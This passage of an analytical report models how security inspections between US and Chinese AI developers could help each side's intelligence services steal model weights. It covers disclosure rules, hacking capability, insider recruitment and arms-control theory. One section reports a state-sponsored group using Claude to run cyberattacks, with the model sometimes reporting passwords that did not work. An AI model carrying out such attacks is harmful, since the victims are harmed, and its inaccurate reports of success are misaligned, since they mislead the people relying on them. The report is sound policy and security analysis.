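| Both models are worth 100 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| S's services knew as little as W's (0.8 for both) | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| S acts faster, so its findings survive with a chance of 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Both developers repair quickly (survival 0.05) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| An isolated site (see below) | 13.5 | 1.8 |

For the isolated site, suppose each developer keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, and neither side's spies have learned much about the other's network. A finding therefore has a 0.9 chance of being new to either state. Only a very capable service can exploit it, so S keeps its 0.5 chance of access while W's falls to 0.05. S also works faster, so the chance of survival is 0.6 for S and 0.4 for W. S's gain is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 13.5, and W's is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 1.8.

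In the starting case, S's skill added less to what it gained from inspections, because the same skill that would let it use a fact had already let it collect the fact. At the isolated site, S had lacked the information to use that skill. Inspections supply the information, so S's skill and its access each make the other more useful.

Let *s*, between 0 and 1, be both a service's strength and its chance of turning a new fact into access. Let *ks* be the chance that the service already knew the fact, where *k* is high for a developer that strong services can easily spy on and low for one they can't. The first two factors of the formula then multiply to *s*(1 − *ks*). If *k* is 0.9, this is 0.22 for a weak service (*s* = 0.3), 0.28 for a middling one (0.55) and 0.17 for a strong one (0.9), so the middling service gains most. If *k* is 0.4, the product rises steadily with strength, from 0.26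 for the weak service to 0.58 for the strong one. In this model, a stronger service always gains more when *k* is below a half.

W therefore risks the most from S's inspectors at the sites it has protected best against S's spies, and the least at sites S has already broken into.

The formula overstates the gain for a service that already has another way to steal the model. If its chance of success without the inspection is *b*, and the finding gives it an independent chance *q*, the finding raises its overall chance by (1 − *b*)*q*. With *b* at 0.5, S's gain in the first example drops from 3.0 to 1.5. W also cannot simply add up the gains from a hundred findings, because S needs to steal the model only once.

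W may also lose more than S gains. If S has better models, W's stolen model may be of little use to S, but W would still have lost its secret and perhaps its customers' trust.

The first factor is also very hard for W to estimate, because W does not know what S knows. W can get an upper limit by assuming that every finding would be new to S. In the first example this gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10, more than three times the original estimate. W has the most control over the third factor, survival, because its developer makes the repairs.

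### Official routes from inspectors to spies

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that findings reach the intelligence services. The United States and China both have official procedures for handling knowledge of software flaws, but neither country's procedure would keep an inspector's findings from its own intelligence services.

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2021 and appear to still be in force. A company that learns of a flaw in a network product it makes must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry shares reports with the police ministry and with the national computer emergency centre. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced a further route from the emergency centre to an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence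 service. The rules also forbid giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

The Chinese government has shown that it wants to be told promptly about security flaws. In late 2021, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a serious flaw in widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the software's American maintainers.

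The two-day duty falls on companies that make products, so it would not directly bind a Chinese official who inspected an American developer, and that official would report to Beijing anyway. The rule could matter more on American visits to China. If American inspectors told a Chinese supplier about a flaw in its product so that it could be fixed, the supplier would have to report the flaw to the ministry. Chinese intelligence services might then learn of a flaw in a product that other countries also use.

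US federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret and perhaps exploit it. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017) quotes the charter as covering flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known", and Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reports that the National Security Council oversees the process. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 fiscal year, but the government did not publish how many it kept secret.

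This process begins only after an agency has the information, so it doesn't keep findings from the intelligence services. At best, it would lead the government to tell a Chinese company's supplier about a flaw that American inspectors had found. The charter also doesn't cover poor configuration, such as an approval rule that lets one person export the weights, and a security inspection would probably find many such problems.

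The process was still in use in September 2026, when two former White House cybersecurity officials argued for changing it. Healey and Daniel (2026) contend in *After the Flood* that the growing number of flaws AI finds has outpaced the old way of deciding which ones to keep for offensive operations. If AI makes flaws plentiful, each one is worth less to an intelligence agency, so the agency gives up less by disclosing it.

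Washington has meanwhile added a defensive channel. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse in which government and industry voluntarily work together to find and fix software flaws. The clearinghouse now operates as Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, but its members include the director of the National Security Agency, the country's main hacking and interception service, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The agency also has a defensive role. On the day of the PHP repair, it joined the FBI in urging organisations to update their systems or take them offline, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from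 NSA, FBI*.

In both countries, knowledge of flaws ends up with organisations that also break into foreign networks. Companies join the American clearinghouse by choice, while Chinese companies must report flaws, but this difference would probably do little to reassure a Chinese developer deciding what to show American inspectors.

When S's inspectors find a flaw in a program that W's developer uses, S's own developer may well use that program too. If so, S has to choose between keeping a way into W's developer and closing a way into its own. The American process exists to weigh such choices, and it will often lead to the flaw being fixed. S faces no such conflict over the layout of W's data centre, the names of its suppliers or the roles of its staff, because S's own developer gains nothing if S passes those facts back or forgets them. Neither country's rules on software flaws cover them.

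## What the United States and China could each do with findings

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit the leading American AI developer, American inspectors visit the leading Chinese one, and both governments pass everything they learn to their intelligence services. How much each country gains depends on how good its hackers are, what its intelligence service already knew, how quickly that service acts and what the other side's model is worth to it. These factors do not all favour the same country.

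### Who has the better hackers

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, put the United States alone in its top tier of cyber powers in June 2021, after a two-year assessment of 15 countries. It compared them in seven categories, including strategy and command, defence, intelligence gathering and offensive operations. The method was qualitative, according to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising*, so the ranking reflects analysts' judgement rather than a calculated score. China shared the second tier with six other countries, and the institute thought its core defences were weak. It judged American offensive capability "probably more developed than that of any other country", but added that the United States had demonstrated little of it. TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*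 reports that the institute put the gap at a decade or more.

Only two of the seven categories, intelligence gathering and offensive operations, bear directly on stealing a model. A country with hackers as skilled as any other's could still be kept in the second tier by its ratings in the other five.

A week later Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China’s Cyber Capabilities*, warned against taking comfort from the ranking. He argued that the success of spying depends on the value of the intelligence a state gets from it, and that China often collects information that may only become useful years later. One of his examples is the theft, discovered in 2015, of sensitive data on millions of people connected to the US government. A list of staff roles from a security inspection, for example, could make such an archive useful.

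*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, scored 30 countries on eight objectives. For each objective, it multiplied a country's capability, averaged from a set of indicators, by its intent, judged from published strategies, rhetoric and attributed operations. A country's total was the sum of its eight results. The United States came first and China second. Several of the objectives, such as watching one's own population or shaping technical standards, have nothing to do with inspections. The United States also led China on collecting foreign intelligence, but China led on growing national technology, which includes industrial espionage as well as lawful research. The theft of a model from a company could reasonably count under either of these two objectives.

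Voo and colleagues admit that their index ranks secretive states, including China, too low. They also could not measure how sophisticated attacks were. Because they use attributed operations, hackers raise their country's score only if they are caught, and this distortion is hard to correct.

More recent assessments put China higher. In April 2026 the Dutch military intelligence service judged that China "now probably stands on an equal footing with the United States" in offensive capability, according to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. The service credited a 2024 reorganisation that gave the Chinese military a separate Cyberspace Force. It estimated that it and others detected only a limited proportion of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. The service can study Chinese attacks on Dutch networks but presumably sees far less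 of American operations in Chinese networks, so it had very different evidence for each country.

Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further the following month, arguing in *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* that China is ahead in offensive operations. Her case rests largely on numbers and organisation. Universities, hacking contests and cyber militias train hundreds of thousands of people, and private companies search for software flaws, which Chinese law requires them to report. She also warns against seeing China as invincible.

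American officials have been more guarded. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and MeriTalk reports almost the same wording from the year before. "Active and persistent" describes how often China attacks and how long it keeps trying, and a country could do both without having the best hackers. The White House's cyber strategy claims capabilities "that the rest of the world can only begin to imagine", but the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this is unrealistic because China has become a peer competitor. Intelligence agencies write threat assessments for the Congress that funds them, and a strategy document is partly meant to frighten rivals, so the assessment probably overstates the threat and the strategy probably overstates American capabilities.

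Over five years, opinions have moved from a decade's gap between the two countries to rough equality. Chinese hackers surely improved, but some of the shift may reflect what investigators happened to discover. Both countries belong to the small group of states that RAND's top security level is meant to defend against, and no published evidence shows which is better at hacking.

### Operations that have come to light

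Two Chinese hacking campaigns account for much of the change in opinion. Microsoft and the American government, with its closest allies, exposed the first, Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies added that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The targets included energy, water and transport systems. The Record reports that American and allied officials attribute the group to the Chinese military and think it is preparing to disrupt these systems in a future conflict, most likely over Taiwan. A service that will hold unused access for years could also keep a data centre's layout on file until it had a reason to sabotage the site.

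The second, Salt Typhoon, came to light in autumn 2024 and targeted telephone and internet companies. In August 2025, 13 countries attributed it to three Chinese technology companies working for Beijing. CSIS reports that the hackers reached systems that law enforcement uses for wiretapping and could pick out individuals from a vast amount of data, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates. Two years on, American officials still could not say with confidence that the hackers were out. If an inspection report named the four people who approve transfers of model weights, an intelligence service with that access might already hold their call records.

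Attributions from Washington can also be shaky. In August 2026 the Justice Department said that a Chinese company whose clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military had run two hacking platforms (CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, 2026). An FBI affidavit alleged operations going back to 2018 (de Guzman's *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, the department issued a revised statement that described the well-known bodies it had named as targets, which does not establish that the hackers got in (The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges*, 2026). In October, NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in an advisory about another campaign by hackers linked to the Chinese government.

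Most of what the public knows about American operations in China comes from Chinese accusations. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of penetrating the National Time Service Center, the institute in Xi'an that maintains China's standard time. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025), the ministry said the NSA began exploiting flaws in staff members' mobile phones on 25 March 2022 and used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers from 18 April 2023. The ministry also claimed that the NSA used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" (Fortune, 2025). *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) lists possible consequences ranging from power cuts to failed space launches, but the ministry did not claim that any of these had happened.

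A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained in August 2026 that the United States had never responded to the accusation. That silence is weak evidence that the accusation is true, because American agencies rarely comment on such charges, true or false. If the ministry's account is right, the NSA used the phones and credentials of individual employees, and an inspector's notes on staff roles would help with that approach.

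In April 2025, Chinese police named three alleged NSA agents and accused the agency of attacks during the Asian Winter Games in Harbin (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) contains a claim more relevant to AI developers. An unnamed security expert told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that a group called NightEagle had been stealing from China's leading technology companies since 2023 and, as the country's large AI models improved, had begun sustained attacks on organisations that deploy them. The expert grouped these attacks with activity originating in the United States, but readers cannot check this from the article.

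Better evidence of American ability comes from American documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Newspapers reported from these files in March 2014 that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Huawei was a large, security-conscious technology company, much like a leading AI developer today, although the files are now more than a decade old.

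The public list contains more Chinese operations than American ones, but that doesn't show which country is more capable. American security firms and allied governments routinely publish what they find, while Chinese victims mostly stay quiet until their government decides to speak. American hackers may also be fewer, more selective or harder to catch.

### Recruiting people

A state can also exploit findings through an insider, and insiders are easier to find at American AI companies than at Chinese ones. Engineers at the American companies list their jobs on public networking sites, speak at conferences and travel freely. Many also come from abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Birthplace is no evidence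 of disloyalty, but Chinese officials could put pressure on researchers by threatening their relatives in China. Chinese laboratories have no comparable group of Americans.

Several such cases have reached American courts. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, courted engineers at American aviation companies by inviting them to China to give talks. He was arrested in Belgium in 2018, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors pointed to his plans for a company in China and his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and did not need to show that a spy had recruited him. Even a poor and isolated state can get people inside American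 firms. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that North Koreans have used false credentials to get IT jobs at unwitting companies. It also regards insiders as a growing threat, particularly to well-defended targets.

Recruiting in China is harder. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. William Burns, then the agency's director, said in 2023 that it had made progress in rebuilding its network, and in 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. The videos could mean that the agency is still short of sources, or that it has rebuilt its network and wants to look as though it is struggling.

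Beijing's own announcements show that foreign intelligence services have succeeded in recruiting Chinese citizens. In August 2023 the Ministry of State Security publicised two cases of citizens whom it said the CIA had recruited abroad, one in Italy and one in Japan. In March 2025 it announced a death sentence for a former research institute engineer who had sold secrets to an unnamed foreign service. The ministry publishes such cases partly to frighten others, so they are little help in estimating how many it has missed. American newspapers have also reported that Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which would remove one of the easier ways to meet them.

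China also has a legal advantage. The Dutch report noted that Chinese citizens, companies and organisations must cooperate with state intelligence. American law can compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, but it does not oblige an AI company's engineer to spy for the government while travelling.

Chinese services are therefore better placed to recruit an insider named in a report, but they need the report less because they can find many of the names online. American officers find it harder to learn who does what inside a Chinese laboratory, and harder still to meet them. An inspection would let American officials spend several days with those people. For recruitment alone, American services might therefore gain more from each name, provided they could act on it under heavy surveillance.

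### AI models as hackers' tools

Since 2025 a state's ability to use a finding has depended partly on its access to AI. In November that year Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, in a campaign the company had noticed in September. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

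The group was Chinese and the model American, so a country's hackers can use a better model than their own country's developers make, though with less secrecy. Anthropic could see what the group was doing, and it closed the group's accounts and told the victims. An open Chinese model running on the group's own machines would have been less capable, but no company could have monitored its use.

The capability gap between American and Chinese models is easier to estimate than most things in this comparison, because anyone can test a public model. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A lead of that length can matter a great deal in hacking if the newest models can do something that last year's could not. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the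 United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI-driven attacks on advanced systems might be months away (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

The larger American advantage is in models that outsiders cannot use. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and at first planned to let only trusted testers use its strongest cyber capabilities. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models. CSIS mentions suggestions that China several years ago built its own equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. If true, that would overturn most of this comparison, but the public performance of Chinese models makes it hard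 to believe.

Until this summer, the published results mostly concerned software flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken a proposed digital signature scheme and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for stored and transmitted data. Neither result affected systems in use.

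On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

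*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA had called for a faster move to the new standards three days earlier, citing private disclosures from AI companies. American agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

So for some time, two American firms and their government knew of weaknesses that nobody else is publicly known to have found by then. The companies will not reveal how long this lasted. Weaknesses that pose "no immediate threat to the public" might still be exploitable by a state with a very large computing budget. The United States could be using them already or may have no practical way to do so. An intelligence service that could read more of its rival's traffic would be better at exploiting what inspectors reported, but it would also need inspectors less.

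China may not be far behind. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and if Chinese models trail by about seven months, one of them might find the same weaknesses in 2027. Chinese researchers also now know that there are weaknesses to find, and in mathematics that kind of hint is often useful.

Because of these discoveries, inspecting the companies could expose more than their security practices. A Chinese inspector sent to check how OpenAI guards its weights would be visiting a company that holds details of flaws in the world's encryption, along with unreleased models that can help find more. Even under close escort, the inspector might learn which teams handle such work or how they communicate with the government. Caputo and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, described cooperation between the AI companies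 and the government as essential to national security. He would be unlikely to welcome such an inspection.

American inspectors in China would face a similar difficulty. A Chinese developer must help the intelligence services if they ask, and it may do military work that it would not want foreigners to see. In both countries, the host would be protecting its government's tools as well as its own product. If China stole an unreleased American model, it would gain a hacking tool as well as a commercial product, and could better exploit the next finding.

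### Acting before a finding expires

China would probably act on findings faster, although the evidence is thin. CSIS contrasts a loose Chinese network of companies and agencies, which can move fast and recover quickly from disruption, with rigid American arrangements for buying hacking tools. It also criticises cuts to American cyber agencies since 2025. The Dutch found that Chinese hackers had adapted flexibly throughout 2025, and that teams within one military unit were competing to find flaws in the same kind of device. Such competition wastes effort but tends to produce results quickly. If the group that broke into about two dozen servers soon after the PHP repair was Chinese, it is another example of this speed.

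In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that the NSA planned five new internal organisations, including one for China and one for AI (cited in Global Times, *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, 2026). Reorganisations usually slow an agency down before they speed it up, and it is too early to tell whether this one will help.

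If developers repaired flaws before the inspectors went home, most of China's advantage here would disappear.

### What each side has to lose

The American developer probably has the more valuable model to lose. Its best models are closed and some months ahead of China's, so a successful theft would give China a better model than it could make. Export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips, but probably not enough to stop its hackers from using a stolen model. However, a stolen model that is seven months ahead may be ordinary a year later. Chinese developers can also copy some of an American model's abilities without a break-in, lawfully or otherwise, by training on its answers.

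American spies would gain less from stealing Chinese model weights than Chinese spies would from stealing American ones, because Chinese models are somewhat weaker and many of the leading ones are already public. An unreleased Chinese model would still interest American intelligence as evidence of what China can do, and a model that the Chinese military relied on could be a valuable target for sabotage, even if neither was worth much commercially. If China's best developers stopped releasing their models publicly, or caught up, the Americans would have more to gain from stealing them.

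American inspectors, however, would learn more that was new, because Chinese developers disclose less about their security. The CIA expected much the same of collateral information in 1951. American companies publish long accounts of their security policies, their staff talk to journalists, and some of their security failures become public. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the previous year and read employees' discussions, though the company believed he was a private individual with no foreign ties. This comparison covers only public knowledge. If the claims about NightEagle are right, American services may have been reading Chinese engineers' email for years. Chinese services may have had as much access in California, or more.

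The two differences could roughly cancel out. Suppose the American model is worth twice as much to China as the Chinese model is to the United States. The gains would then be equal only if American services were twice as likely as Chinese ones to learn something new, use it to get in, and do so in time. If 80% of findings were new to the Americans and 50% to the Chinese, the Americans would be 1.6 times as likely to learn something new, and a further 25% advantage in skill or speed would make the gains equal. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the two governments could replace them with good ones. But if the aim is to steal weights, China probably gains somewhat more from mutual inspections at the end of 2026, mainly because the American models are better. If the aim is to learn about a rival's AI industry in general, the United States probably gains more.

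| Factor | Who probably has the advantage | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Neither clearly | Strong that both are very good, weak on which is better |
| Number of trained hackers | China | Moderate |
| Turning names into insiders | China | Moderate, from court cases and the two countries' openness |
| AI tools for hacking | United States | Strong for public models, weak for what the services use |
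| Acting quickly | China | Weak |
| Learning something new from an inspection | United States | Moderate for public knowledge, very weak for secret knowledge |
| Value of the rival's model to a thief | China | Strong while the American lead lasts |

Secrecy distorts the first row most. Every ranking depends on operations that someone caught and chose to publicise, and the people who publish are mostly American or allied, so the record probably understates what the United States has done and may make China look either clumsier or more formidable than it is. The row on learning something new has the same weakness, because the public evidence on recruitment comes from agents who were caught. Outsiders are best able to check the value of the models, because they can use the public ones, but nobody outside the companies had been able to test the models in the December announcement.

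## When unequal capacity rules out an agreement

W may badly want to know how safe S's models are and still refuse to exchange inspectors. A minister who advised refusal could argue as follows:

1. Neither side can be sure that the other's developer is secure without access that would also help an attacker.
2. S would gain more from that access than W would.
3. W should judge the agreement by the gap between the two gains.
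4. Nothing S could offer would make up for the gap.

If all four claims are true, W should refuse, even though an agreement would leave both sides with fewer leaks to worry about. The claim that one side would gain more is easy to accept, because two states' gains will almost never be exactly equal. If the United States and China exchanged inspectors now, China would probably get somewhat more help in stealing weights. But nearly every treaty benefits one party more than another, and governments still sign them. The minister's case therefore depends on the other three claims: that inspection requires revealing access, that the gap is important, and that nothing can make up for it.

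### The price of assurance

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that reassures a rival also helps it attack. They find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

The trade-off disappears when a state can check on its rival without the rival's help. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships without giving anyone a right to inspect. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told which they were making. At the other extreme, UN inspectors in Iraq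 in the 1990s needed to search palaces that also held secrets about Saddam Hussein's personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Agreements failed for almost every technology that was widely used and had military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart, including drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but states keep the technology away from most of their other activities and have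 been able to accept intrusive inspections.

AI developers look like candidates for the dead zone, although this evidence does not settle it. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support weapons, such as code-breaking, and many military uses of AI are of that kind. Security inspectors would also be checking how well a company guards certain files, regardless of whether its work is civilian or military. But they could not judge this from outside, and inside a leading developer they would see a lot of unrelated business and government work.

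Technologies can leave the dead zone or come closer to it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had also become easier to recognise, since by the 1970s underground silos looked nothing like civilian launch sites.

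The minister is right that assurance about AI security requires access. The amount of access needed depends on which attackers W wants S's developer to withstand. Negotiators can also redesign inspections to provide the same assurance while revealing less, as they did for the 1987 INF Treaty on medium-range missiles.

### Does the gap matter?

The advice to judge by the gap is a version of the *relative-gains* argument, which divided scholars of international relations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, defended the realist school, which holds that states watch their power relative to others because no world government will protect them. On this view a state will turn down an agreement that brings it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. Grieco put the idea into a formula:

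value of an agreement = own gain − sensitivity × (partner's gain − own gain)

He thought that sensitivity was always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula doesn't always lead to refusal. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and its sensitivity is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the state should sign even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also argued that a state should compare an agreement with what would happen without one. A state facing destruction would join an alliance that saved it, even if its ally gained far more. Similarly, W would not be perfectly safe without inspections, because S's hackers are presumably already at work.

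In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much smaller one when more states are involved, because a state that turns down a good agreement with one competitor may fall behind the others. This does little to ease the problem between the United States and China, because no third country has AI developers to match theirs.

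Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern with relative gains to their circumstances rather than their preferences. In his model, a state that cares only about its own welfare still worries about a partner's larger gain if the partner could later use that gain against it. The worry disappears when states would lose too much by using force. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed the realist argument away and that Powell had overlooked other reasons for caring about the gap in gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows.

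Powell's explanation fits security inspections well, because what S learns about W's defences is useful mainly for harming W. It also means that the size of the gap is a poor guide. If S could use its findings to cripple W's only leading developer, W should refuse even if both sides learned the same amount. The minister ought to ask what S could do to W with the findings, and what W would gain in return.

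### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's model puts both of these on one scale. The model is about weapons, so "arming" here stands for whatever an agreement forbids. For S and W, that might be neglecting security, or secretly giving model weights to an ally and claiming they were stolen.

In the basic version, only one state might cheat and only the other monitors. The two dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a division or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can then secretly invest in arming, which is costly and may fail. The monitoring state may notice, and is more likely to if the other state is open. If the arming succeeds, everyone finds out, and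 the newly armed state can demand a better division.

Without an agreement, the state that can arm does so, and both sides bear the costs of the arming or of the response to it. An agreement would save those costs, and the monitoring state can use the saving to reward restraint. The reward works only if cheats are likely enough to lose it. With the paper's symbols simplified, cheating does not pay if

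*d* × [*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *G* ≥ *d* × *p* × *B* − *c*

Here *G* is what the agreement saves, *t* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm, and *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one round. *B* is how much better off a state is when newly armed than when caught and punished, *c* is the cost of trying, and *d* is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, either because it gets caught or because its new weapons reveal the cheating. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

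For example, if *d* is 0.9, *p* 0.1, *G* 0.5, *B* 4 and *c* 0.1, the right side is 0.26. The left side reaches that when *t* is about 0.53, so monitoring must catch at least 53% of attempts. If new weapons were worth 5 instead of 4, it would have to catch about 75%. This minimum is the *transparency requirement*. If satellites and spies can meet it, the two states can agree without inspections, as with the interwar battleships; otherwise the monitored state has to allow inspections.

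Opening up is dangerous because the monitoring state learns things that would help it in a conflict. Above some level of openness, it would rather attack using that knowledge than keep the agreement. The *security requirement* is the highest level at which it still prefers the agreement. To set this level, Coe and Vaynman add what the monitoring state could get by attacking to what the monitored state could get by refusing inspection and arming openly. The agreement divides a fixed total, and it has to give each state at least what that state could get without it.

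An agreement is possible if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the monitored state. If access reveals nothing useful to an attacker, such a level always exists, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitored state can safely open up until cheating is no longer worthwhile. If each increase in access reveals a lot, the highest safe level may be too low to deter cheating, and then no agreement is possible without changing the inspections themselves.

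In the model's no-agreement case, the closed state stays closed so that its rival cannot use what inspectors would see. It is not trying to hide its arming, which the rival already assumes. A government that turns inspectors away may therefore have no violation to hide, and W's refusal would not show that its developer was careless.

### When both sides inspect

S and W would inspect each other, a case Coe and Vaynman cover in their online appendix. Under Proposition 6, an agreement in which both sides open up can exist only if the amounts each could secure by breaking it add up to no more than the total at stake. A state could break it by attacking while the other side is open, by ending inspections of itself and going back to competition, or by cheating while the inspections continue. The best of these options for a state sets the least it will accept from an agreement. Corollary 6 adds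 that an agreement is possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both sides, and impossible if it is too severe for either.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the unequal states S and W have a total value of 10 to divide. Without an agreement, S would get 4 and W 3.5, and the other 2.5 would be lost to theft, extra defences and accidents. Assurance requires an access level of 0.6 on both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each state's exploitation rate is how much a full unit of access would add to what it could get by breaking the agreement. With a rate of 2, S could get 4 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2 by breaking it.

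| Exploitation rates (S, W) | S could secure by breaking | W could secure by breaking | Sum | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 3.5 and 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 4.5 and 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.5 | No |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 10.5 | No |

Whether an agreement is possible depends on the sum of the two states' rates, not on how unequal they are, because both temptations together cannot exceed the 2.5 that an agreement would save. A very unequal pair with rates of 3.5 and 0.5 can reach an agreement, since their sum of 4 allows access of up to 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625, just above the required 0.6. Two equally skilled rivals with rates of 2.5 each cannot, since their sum of 5 allows only 0.5.

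Inequality does affect how the benefit is divided. With equal rates, each side comes out at least 1.2 better off than without an agreement. With rates of 3.5 and 0.5, S must be guaranteed 6.1, which is 2.1 more than it would get without an agreement, while W may end up with as little as 3.8, a gain of 0.3. S gets most of the benefit because it could do more damage by walking away, even if it never does. In effect, W accepts a smaller share in return for S not using what its inspectors have learned.

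The minister imagines S paying W to make up for the gap, but in this case S could pay at most 0.1 before it would prefer to break the agreement. Dividing the same total differently therefore won't help much, though payments or penalties that changed what S could get by breaking the deal might. If W cares only about its own payoff, it is still slightly better off signing. If it also cares about the gap, Grieco's formula can be applied to both outcomes. Without an agreement, W has 3.5 and trails S by 0.5. With one, it has at most 3.9 and trails by 2.2, so it should refuse if its sensitivity to the gap is above about 0.24. With equal rates, W's best outcome is 4.8 against S's 5.2, which is better for W than no agreement at any sensitivity.

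### What the model leaves out

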